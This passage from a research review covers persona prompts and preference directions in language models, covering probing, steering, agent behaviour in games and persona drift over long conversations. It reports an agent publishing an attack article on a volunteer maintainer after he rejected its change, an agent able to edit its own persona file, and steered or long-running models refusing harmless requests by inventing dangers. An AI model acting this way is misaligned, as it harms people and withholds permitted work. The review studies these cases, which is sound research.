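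Gilg and colleagues repeated the test with seven personas: the Assistant, Kross, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They fitted a probe on each persona and applied it to each of the others. In all 42 pairings, the probe fitted on the first persona predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

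However, a transferred probe keeps a strong bias towards the persona it was fitted on. In the 30 pairings that didn't involve the Assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with that persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. A mathematician's probe applied to the slacker therefore tends to give scores closer to the mathematician's preferences than the slacker's. Fitting one probe on several personas improved average transfer, which rose from 0.49 with one persona to 0.71 with four when the total number of tasks was held at 2,000.

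Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who both also worked on the study by Gilg and colleagues, give a stronger reading of these results in *Where is the Mind?*. They write that the preference vector is weakly active for a phishing email under the Assistant and strongly active for one under the evil persona, so it tracks what the current persona prefers. However, when Gilg and colleagues compared scores for harmful requests with scores for harmless rewrites of them, the Kross prompt clearly reversed the order only on Gemma, and only in activations at the end of a reply the researchers had supplied. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without reversing.

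### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector affects choices by adding a multiple of it to Gemma's activations at the tokens of one task and subtracting the same amount at the tokens of the other. With additions of up to 6% of the typical size of the activations, the chance that Gemma chose the favoured task went from about 1% to about 99%. This worked under every persona they tried. When they altered only one task under the Kross prompt, the chance of choosing it ranged from 26% to 72%.

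In the earlier report, steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The earlier experiment used a direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62, but the later study found that steering worked well only at layers 17 to 26, with a peak at layer 23. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

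In a further experiment, the researchers gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders, copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run, and pasted them into the other. This changed the choice in 57% of 9,611 tests. When they pasted activations at one layer at a time, the choice changed mainly at layers 28 to 34, just after the layers where steering works. So Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks as it reads them, store a choice at the end of the message, and use it when it starts to reply. Part of what it stores is only the chosen task's position, first or second. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the pasted activations still changed the choice 31% of the time, compared with 84% for the original tasks in the same set of tests.

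The preference vector can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma can make nearly all the same choices without it. When Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from the activations at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99% of pairs. They suggest that other directions also carry the information. They also mention that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. The second explanation fits the data poorly, since removing a random direction changed between about 4% and 25% of choices.

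### Whether the direction tracks obedience

Instruction-following can explain most of these findings without involving preferences. The prompt specifies what the character wants, the model follows it, and the probe detects which task best fits the instructions.

The persona prompts make this objection harder to dismiss, because several of them name the preferred tasks. The mathematician's prompt lists "proofs, competition math, formal logic", and competition maths is one of the five sources of tasks. The slacker's prompt recommends questions that take one sentence to answer. The strategist's expresses contempt for friendly emails and homework help, and Kross's lists threatening messages and acts of sabotage. Aura's describes the same kind of choice the experiment uses, saying which of two tasks Aura would rather do. A model that picks the named tasks shows that it can follow a description,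 as models did with the preference profiles in the economic games.

Gilg and colleagues offer six replies of varying strength. The main one is that steering can make a persona act against its prompt. If the preference vector meant "follow the persona prompt more closely", adding it under the Kross prompt should push the model towards the harmful task, no matter which task's tokens the researchers altered. Instead, Gemma chose whichever task the researchers steered it towards, even a harmless one. This rules out the vector being a general control for obedience, but it could still be a local marker that means something like "this is the task to do", which a persona prompt, a direct instruction or the model's training could all attach to a task.

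The best evidence against the objection comes from models trained to have a particular character, which have no persona prompt to obey. The researchers fitted a probe on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to the versions that Maiya and colleagues had trained. For all eleven characters, the probe predicted preferences better than the ordinary model's utilities did. The gain was largest for a malicious character, whose utilities correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. But the researchers picked the best of five layers separately for each character, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

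The prompts that set cheese against maths also help. They give the model two competing considerations and no rule for trading one against the other, so the probe must reflect how the model resolves the conflict. The remaining replies carry less weight:

- Steering still worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message. The prompt was still part of the context, though, so the model could still follow it.
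- The researchers fitted the original probe without any persona prompt. They acknowledge that this is an argument and not evidence, since a signal for obedience could happen to correlate with the Assistant's preferences.
- Steering on open-ended requests changed the default Assistant's attitude. At one extreme it declined harmless requests by inventing dangers, and at the other it turned down work as beneath it. Neither looks like greater or lesser obedience.

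A reader of the earlier report raised a related worry that the probe detects whatever is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe scores each task alone, so it can't be detecting which of two options the model is about to write. But each task is itself a request, and the activations might represent how readily the model will comply. When Gilg and colleagues left the main collection of harmful requests out of the fitting, the direction hardly changed (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction), so refusal of harmful requests isn't the main source of the signal.

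The probe was fitted on choices between tasks, but it also gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than liking a task. On Gemma, the gap between the average scores was 1.9 standard deviations under the default Assistant. Under a prompt describing a compulsive liar, the gap was −1.84, meaning false statements scored higher. If the direction represents what the current character would endorse, that could explain both results, as well as why a prompt that assigns an interest raises the scores of matching tasks.

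So obedience to the persona prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, but the experiments don't distinguish a character's liking for a task from a more general sense of what fits that character. Neither would necessarily amount to a desire. A cleaner test would use biographies that mention no tasks or tastes, like the one for Linnea the librarian, and check whether the probe predicts which tasks the model avoids.

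### Failures on Qwen and on a trained persona

The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering along it had almost no effect on Qwen. The largest difference between steering up and steering down was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. This was a small pilot, with ten pairs of tasks at each of six layers, but additions up to 40 times larger didn't produce a clear effect either. Qwen-3.5-122B uses a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in such models. The evidence that the direction influences choices therefore comes only from Gemma.

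Transfer also failed for a persona trained into the weights. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, and a probe fitted on this version predicted its preferences at 0.71. The default Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05, both close to no transfer. Fine-tuning may have created a new preference signal instead of changing the setting of the old one. Or larger models may keep personas more separate than smaller ones do, in which case the sharing on Gemma would partly reflect its limited size. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because transfer to trained characters succeeded on a small Llama model and failed on a large Qwen one.

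An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 version claims only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas the researchers tested.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers have found other directions that change with the persona, and it is easy to confuse them with the preference vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. As Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Steering at the Source*, it starts with five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair written to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 replies. The researchers average the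 activations over the tokens of each reply and subtract:

persona vector = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

A judge model can filter the replies first. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of replies only if the judge scored the first at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the second below 50.

The *Assistant Axis* of Lu and colleagues also comes from a subtraction, but between the default Assistant and the average of many role-played characters.

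To check that this direction matters without choosing it in advance, they ran principal component analysis on the average activations for each role. This method finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The first ran from roles such as ghost and bard at one end to reviewer and consultant at the other. It was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, and the default Assistant lay almost at one extreme of it.

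| Direction | What researchers compare or fit | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Replies with and without a trait | The reply expresses that trait |
| Assistant Axis | The default Assistant and many other characters | The model is close to its default character |
| Preference vector | Activations for single tasks, fitted to utilities | The model would tend to choose this task under the current prompt |

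A persona's position on the Assistant Axis is a poor predictor of its preferences. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. The prompt "You adore cheese" might hardly move a model along this axis while raising the preference score of every task about cheese.

The effect of adding the preference vector depends on what the model's current character favours, whereas adding a persona vector for evil makes a model express malice whatever character it started with. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector under the Kross prompt, a judge's rating of evilness on questions about the self rose from 3.14 to 4.9. When they added it to the default Assistant, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

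Persona vectors are also awkward for measuring an interest, because steering may add little to a trait the model already shows. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait *natural* if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Steering had its largest effects on traits the default character lacks, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. All nine traits related to working as an agent, including curiosity, were natural in both models, so a prompt that describes an assistant as curious may produce little measurable change.

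These directions can also depend on the language of the text used to find them. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Noise explains some but not most of the gap for Swahili, since two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Gilg and colleagues' probe might also depend on the language of its tasks.

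Some of this structure exists before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B when they used replies from the trained version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable persona vectors early in pre-training, though their cosine similarity to the final ones started at only about 0.3. These results fit the earlier report's finding that a base model's activations predict a fair amount about the trained model's preferences.

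### What personas share

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the question of sharing with a different tool, a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations into a small number of recurring components, called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers used one on Gemma-3-4B while the model replied to emotional messages, either as the default Assistant or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy.

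The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every character, including the dog. Characters in stories that the model wrote on request mostly lacked the Assistant's features, so playing a character and writing about one seem to work differently inside the model. But the personas had fewer features in common at later layers. All five characters shared 24 of the 108 features that passed the researchers' filters at an early layer, 20 of 225 at a middle layer and 9 of 196 at a later one. The later layers had more features specific to a character's manner or subject, such as teaching or machinery.

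This fits the partial transfer that Gilg and colleagues found, though the features concern identity, style and subject matter, and none of the experiments involved choices. It also suggests why a persona can change a model's voice without changing its conduct. Izawa and colleagues found evidence of a similar separation. In two small models, they traced control over persona traits to just three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Changing those heads mainly affected style and had little effect on factual content or the ability to follow instructions. They scored replies and general abilities, so it is unknown whether the same heads affect preferences between tasks.

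Structure that personas only partly share can still be useful. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built directions for deception and sycophancy by contrasting personas such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower. Probes restricted to these directions transferred better to most new datasets than probes on the full activations. The study covered only two small Llama models, but the result agrees with Gilg and colleagues' finding that probes improve when they are fitted on data from several personas.

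In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) found a direction in a model's activations by contrasting passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The model then wrote about "visits" to two zones with meaningless names. They had the model reprocess this text and added the direction only while it read the passages about one zone. Then they stopped adding it and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the stored activations could differ.

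Five of the seven models tended to choose the zone they had associated with the pleasant direction. The effect was not robust in Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered successfully, so the two studies have probably not found the same direction. The effect was about as large when Berg and Kaiser changed the passages to describe another person's visit. The models also shifted their predictions of what a third person who had never been to either zone would choose. They therefore seem to have stored something closer to "this is a good place" than "I liked it there". Gilg and colleagues' preference vector could work in a similar way, as a judgment about the task that depends partly on the current character's tastes. It would help test this to steer one of the tasks while asking the model, under the Kross prompt, to predict what another person would choose.

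## How personas and goals affect conduct in tasks

When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma towards one of two tasks, the model made a single choice. An agent that investigates a fault or plays a board game makes dozens, and its persona prompt seldom covers any of them. The model has to infer what a "methodical" character would do next, while the task also suggests actions.

### One persona in three stories

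Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, compared the influence of the persona with that of the setting. They built three text games with the same structure. In one, a student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island; in another, a support engineer tracks down a computer fault; and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, and at each turn the agent picks from a menu of the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between locations. It can use each source only once per stage.

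The researchers wrote ten personas of about 80 words, based on learning styles such as "methodical" or "sociable". They ran each persona on three models, in seven scenarios per story, three times over, which makes 1,890 sessions. On GPT-4o, the average shares of the agents' actions were:

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
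| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The rest of the actions were moves. All three models read most in the computer story, talked most in the outbreak and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pre-training text, in which engineers consult documentation and detectives examine evidence.

To compare the story with the persona, they calculated how much of the variance each explained. Variance measures how widely a quantity, such as how often an agent reads, is spread around its average. The story explains the part of the variance that comes from differences between the stories' averages, and likewise for the persona. In an invented example, a thorough agent reads 60% of the time in the computer story and 30% in the outbreak story, while a sociable one reads 50% and 20%.

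- The overall average is 40%, and the average squared distance from it is (20² + 10² + 10² + 20²) / 4 = 250.
- The stories average 55% and 25%, each 15 points from 40%, so the story explains 15² / 250 = 90% of the variance.
- The personas average 45% and 35%, each 5 points away, so the persona explains 5² / 250 = 10%.

The story therefore explains nine times as much as the persona. In the real data, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much as the persona for reading, talking and testing. The exception was moving in Llama 3.1 70B, where the persona explained 25% and the story 21%.

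The ratio depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. Learning styles are fairly mild, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left out personas that amount to orders. A character who refused to speak to anybody would have increased the persona's share. The computer story also has five characters to talk to, while the other two have seven, but this small difference can hardly explain a drop from 29% to 6%. The models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) are old, and the ratio may be different in current ones.

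The habits that came with a story didn't reliably help agents succeed. In the computer story, agents that read more succeeded more often (correlations of about 0.34). In the outbreak story, agents that talked more failed more often on GPT-4o (−0.29) but succeeded more often on Llama (0.18). Wang and colleagues conclude that these habits often hurt performance, but the causation could run the other way, because an agent that is stuck may keep asking people questions.

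### Recognising a persona in a new story

Personas had a large effect within a single story. They explained up to 64% of the variance in the computer story, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. A classifier trained on other sessions of the same story identified an agent's persona from its behaviour 31.9% of the time, but one trained on a different story did so only 10.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

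The classifier's mistakes suggest that the personas still affected behaviour in the new story. After training on the computer story, it labelled 97% of the outbreak sessions as the sociable persona. Nearly everyone in the outbreak talks a lot by the standards of the computer story, so the classifier would fail even if the sociable agent were the most talkative one in every story.

Wang and colleagues therefore also compared each persona with the average for its story on 16 measures of behaviour, then correlated these differences between stories to measure the persona's consistency. A score of 1 means that the persona departs from the average in the same way in every story. Five of the ten personas scored above zero on all three models. The sociable persona averaged 0.44 and reached 0.80 on Llama.

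### Taking out the action words

The sociable persona's description contains the words "conversation" and "discussion", which point to an action available in every story. To test whether these words made the persona consistent, the researchers reworded the description for GPT-4o. They changed "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

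The result is less decisive than the percentage suggests. On GPT-4o the persona wasn't very consistent to begin with. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5% of the scores still came out above 0.33. Most of the drop came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the diamond theft, where the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.22. Agents with the rewritten persona still talked more than average in all three stories, though by a smaller margin. The new wording is also jargon, so the model may have had more trouble applying it. A plain sentence about liking to work things out with others would have been a fairer test.

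A second rewrite, of a persona that wants to examine every source once, lowered consistency from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere the paper reports a consistency of about zero for the same persona on GPT-4o, so this result is hard to interpret.

Two personas seem to contradict the idea that action words matter. The "quick and intuitive" one contains none of the words on the researchers' list, yet it ranked second for consistency, while the persona that covers every source contains four and ranked ninth. But the list oddly includes "systematic" and "comprehensive", which name no action, and omits "skim" and "move", although the quick persona's description mentions skimming and moving on. That description does specify conduct, because it sets a pace that an agent can keep in any story. The persona that covers every source also specifies conduct, but it calls for reading, talking and testing alike,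 so it does little to set the agent apart. It is probably more useful to ask whether a description favours some of the available actions over others, which a word count can't show.

Direct orders were more effective than learning styles but didn't cancel the story's influence. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions a particular kind, that kind became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and story. The exception was an order to run tests in the mansion, which had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing there was already as frequent as it could be, but it made up only about a fifth of actions.

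### Naming a move is sometimes not enough

Ludo is a race game in which each player moves four pieces round a board by rolling a die. A player who lands on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, unless the piece is on a safe square. The first player to bring all four pieces home wins. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models 480 positions and asked which piece to move. The models answered either with no persona or as an aggressive, greedy, cautious or unforgiving player.

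Most of the personas had weak effects. Jain and Kumar report that the greedy persona worked best and suggest this is because it gives a concrete goal, getting pieces home, while the others describe a vague style. They also found that asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely made it more aggressive. With this prompt, it captured 88% of the time when it could either capture a piece or reach a safe square, compared with 66% without a persona.

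Their prompts and detailed results don't support the contrast between a concrete goal and a vague style. The prompts for all four personas name particular moves. The aggressive player is told to "Prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible", and the cautious one to move to safe squares. The greedy persona's success also partly reflects what the models did without it. Qwen-Plus, which got one of the highest scores for following that persona, chose to finish a piece over capturing one in 88% of positions with the persona and 80% without any persona. DeepSeek-Chat, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Scout never chose to finish under the greedy persona, although its prompt ranked finishing above capturing.

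The aggressive persona gives the simplest test of a named action. In one set of positions, a capture was available and nothing else competed with it:

| Model | Captures without a persona | Captures as the aggressive player |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 15% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% | 16% |
| Qwen-Plus | 50% | 28% |

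Despite instructions to capture whenever possible, four of the six models captured far less often than a program that picked legal moves at random, which captured 45% of the time.

The models may have failed to identify which move was the capture. The prompt didn't list the legal moves, and the models had to answer with the number of a piece. To find a capture, a model had to add the roll to each piece's position and compare the results with the opponents' positions. In the investigation games, by contrast, the menu labelled every action. One of the economic games in which preference profiles worked well also listed the environmental effect of every move.

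Miscalculation can't be the whole explanation, because personas sometimes had similar effects regardless of what they described. When the choice was between a capture and a safe square, all four personas made Haiku capture more often and Gemma and Scout less often. Gemma's capture rate fell from 34% to 14% with the aggressive persona and to 11% with the cautious one. Haiku's odd response to "play safely" may therefore have had little to do with safety. The prompt also ended with an instruction to choose the best move to win, which gave the model a reason to disregard any persona. With only about 40 positions in each set, some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

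One line of backstory also influenced some of the models. The researchers showed them identical positions with and without a remark that an opponent had earlier captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of the pairs and DeepSeek in 20%, while the other four changed theirs in 6% or fewer.

Models differ just as much in social games. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small open-weight models and found that two of the models cooperated consistently.

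If models struggle to translate a persona into specific actions, an intermediate step should help. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) tested this in a board game of world conquest. Personas associated with strategic thinking improved play only when the researchers first converted them into numerical settings for the game's decisions, which linked each trait to specific choices.

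### Whether the moves change or only the explanations

*Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* looked at chess moves themselves, since a model could explain the same move as a bold attack under one persona and as sound defence under another. It used 800 model calls on 199 positions and four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive, and a beginner who cares about material (the value of the pieces on the board). The program supplied the legal moves, which avoided one of the difficulties found in Ludo.

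With the aggressive persona, the model chose the same move as with the neutral prompt in 26% of cases, compared with 17% for the defensive persona and 29.5% for the beginner. Most moves therefore differed, but the personas may not have caused all the differences, because many chess positions offer several reasonable moves and a model may not pick the same one twice. If two runs with the neutral prompt matched only 30% of the time, the personas would have changed very little.

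The style of the moves is better evidence that personas affect play. The aggressive persona scored highest on the study's measure of attack, which chance alone is unlikely to produce, but it played less accurately than the neutral prompt. The defensive persona played the best moves overall, with 70.5% rated best or good. Asking for defence may have made the model more careful, or defensive play may have happened to suit the positions.

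*Persona Vectors in Games* found that steering a model's activations for persona traits such as altruism changed both its choices and its stated reasons, but that the reasons sometimes did not match the choices. An explanation that fits a persona is therefore poor evidence that the persona affected the choice.

### Curious agents without a task

Cloos and colleagues put agents on a simulated island with no rules or way to win, and gave them a persona file describing them as curious and easily bored. To test the file's effect, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, though a persona might have been expected to matter more there than in a game.

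This suggests that the description of curiosity wasn't what made the original agents build towers and invent sports. But five agents is a small sample, and the comparison relied on a fixed list of activities extracted from the agents' notes, so it could miss differences in how long or how eagerly they did things. The agents also still received the automatic message telling them to continue doing whatever they wanted, and a list of commands that included picking up, placing and throwing objects. With blocks available and nothing else to do, a model may need little curiosity to start stacking them.

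The choice of model had a clearer effect than the persona file. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents, all with the full persona file, did far less than the original agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also ran in different software from the Claude agents, so the model wasn't the only difference. But Claude models also differed from each other. A judge model scored Opus 4.7's first ten hours about five times as high as Haiku 4.5's on each of four signs of play.

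The persona file may still have affected how the agents wrote. It invited them to say "holy shit" when the situation called for it, and one agent said it after discovering that throwing a rock produced new blocks. The comparison without the file covered the agents' activities but not their tone.

Notes about particular techniques had much clearer effects. The agents kept files of what they had learned, and the researchers erased selected passages from three agents' files before giving those agents one-hour tests. One agent had noted that a hard throw of the rock creates extra blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three tests hardly changed. Another had wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased that note.

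The comparison is loose because these notes supplied knowledge and a persona supplies a character. But a note that throwing the rock makes blocks identifies the command to use for a particular result, while "You are naturally curious" is compatible with almost anything an agent could do on the island, including what it would have done anyway.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh published the agent's persona file and its operator's explanation in a follow-up to his Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

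The file, an OpenClaw SOUL.md, contains the lines "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it is right, and to champion free speech. Shambaugh thinks it is easy to see how these lines could lead to the article, and notes that they are tame compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get round a model's safeguards.

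The operator, who remains anonymous, had also given the agent more concrete instructions. It was to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes, and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings on GitHub, the site where the rejection took place. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These instructions may explain the form of the attack at least as well as the persona does. "Don't stand down" could also have led to a polite second attempt or a long argument in the comments. But the agent had a blog and instructions to write there about its dealings with maintainers, so it already had a place to publish a complaint.

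We can't tell from one case which of these mattered, or whether any did. Nobody gave a copy of the agent the same rejection with the default file, or with this file but no blog. The operator switched between models from several companies, so the model may be part of the cause. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator didn't know when two of the most suggestive lines were added. If the agent wrote them, they are partly a result of its conduct as well as a possible cause. Wilson and colleagues cite this case as their reason for not letting agents edit their own SOUL.md.

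It is not even certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator requested or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The evidence that the agent wrote it without direction includes 59 hours of continuous activity and the speed with which it produced long posts. The operator denies ordering the attack, but nobody can check this without the agent's full logs.

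It is also too easy to find an explanation in the file afterwards. Its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole". If the agent had accepted the rejection gracefully, that line would have seemed to explain its behaviour just as well. The case became known because the agent behaved badly, so we can't tell from it how many agents with similar files accepted a rejection quietly.

The island agents nearly provided such a comparison by accident. Their persona file was also modelled on OpenClaw's and likewise told them to have strong opinions, stop hedging and swear when it fits. They had blocks, a rock and a ring, but nobody to quarrel with and nowhere to publish. One agent lost the ring in the sea and built a heart of stones to commemorate it.

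## How long a persona or goal lasts in a conversation

Most persona experiments end after one or a few replies, but the agents on the simulated island ran for thirty hours each, and people can keep a chat open for weeks. A persona can fade in that time, and how fast it fades is separate from how strong it was at the start. *Strength* is how far a prompt moves a model's behaviour from the default at a given moment. *Persistence* is how much of that shift remains later.

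Suppose a judge scores replies from 1 to 5 for being in character, and the default Assistant gets 1. A pirate persona starts at 5 and drops to 2 by the fiftieth turn, while a mildly sarcastic persona starts at 3 and stays there. The pirate persona is stronger at first and would rank higher in a test of only the first turn, but the sarcastic persona is more persistent.

### A hundred rounds in character

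Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured how personas persist in seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and also ran without a character as a baseline.

The conversations lasted 102 rounds, each a user message and a reply. In some, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, hobbies and hopes. In the others, the user sent real requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order the second time, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of a few awkward questions near the end for the persona fading.

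They also wanted to ask hundreds of test questions at different points, and holding a new conversation for each would have cost too much. So they cut each finished conversation at ten points, from no rounds to all of them, and put each piece before every test question. A model might get Lestat's persona prompt, then fifty rounds of Lestat's conversation, then an item from a personality questionnaire. The prompt and the question stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the dialogue in between.

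Judge ratings of replies during the conversations fell for style, staying in role and knowledge of the character's background. In interviews, the ratings were significantly below their starting level only in the final rounds, but when the user set tasks, they were significantly lower by about round 7 and never recovered. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise, however, got worse at about the same rate after both kinds of conversation. The prompt was still in context throughout, since even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the model's context window.

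The answers mostly moved towards the baseline, the model with no persona, and personality scores drifted away from the character's and closer to the baseline's. The researchers also used a program to find word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from the baseline's, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston and "As an AI" for the baseline. After a full conversation, the program found 41% fewer of these patterns (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7%). The two sets of answers had become harder to tell apart, though this doesn't mean that 41% of the persona was lost.

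Refusals fit this pattern less well. Over time the characters refused more harmful requests, as the baseline did. But after long interviews they also refused more harmless ones, though they had refused more of these than the baseline from the start. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave lurid advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds. A long interview may therefore leave a model more guarded than it is by default.

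Larger models lost less of their assigned personas, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a significant amount. Few people chat for 102 rounds, and the researchers report that their conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection. An agent, however, can easily exceed that length in a day.

### Whether later text dilutes the prompt

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that accumulating dialogue dilutes the persona description. An older study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had already proposed a mechanism. In its experiments, pairs of chatbots with different system prompts talked to each other, and Llama 2 70B followed its prompt noticeably less well within eight rounds.

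When a model computes the next token, each of its attention heads spreads weights that add up to 1 over all the tokens so far. Let π be the share that goes to the system prompt. If the weights were even, a prompt of *s* tokens in a context of *t* tokens would get

π = s / t

A 200-token persona would then get 20% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 0.2% at 100,000. Li and colleagues plotted π for one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model, where it did fall over a conversation, but unevenly. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, so the other speaker's text seems to have reduced it far more than the model's own text did.

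The researchers then tried raising π, the share of attention on the prompt, to a power *k* between 0 and 1 and scaling down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbots kept to their prompts better but did somewhat worse on general knowledge. More attention to the prompt therefore helps, but it might help even if something other than a loss of attention had caused the drift.

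One of their side results is hard to explain by dilution alone. The chatbots also began to follow each other's prompts, which they had never seen. A bot told to reply in French could become relentlessly joyful like its partner. Dilution explains why it might stop replying in French, but the joy has to come from its partner's messages.

Researchers can separate dilution from imitation by keeping the length of the text the same and changing its content. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the default Assistant. It gave 23 models either part of a long, real coding session or meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, then asked an unrelated question, such as the model's favourite programming language. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for the default Assistant's usual manner, which includes disclaiming preferences. On the main set of questions, 17 models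 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. A shuffled session or one from an unrelated project had a similar effect, and the gap often appeared at the first point measured instead of growing steadily. These results show that content matters, but they leave open how much length matters, because any effect of length is present in both conditions and cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

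In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test on trading agents by filling the context with examples of the agent answering its messages with meaningless sentences. More examples produced more drift, and the researchers concluded that the agent drifted because it imitated the examples, not because the prompt was further away. But an agent that copies nonsense can't place trades, so a high drift score here may only mean that the agent stopped working.

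Another approach is to repeat the prompt near the end of the text, which should undo any dilution. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated every stretch of four messages for 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

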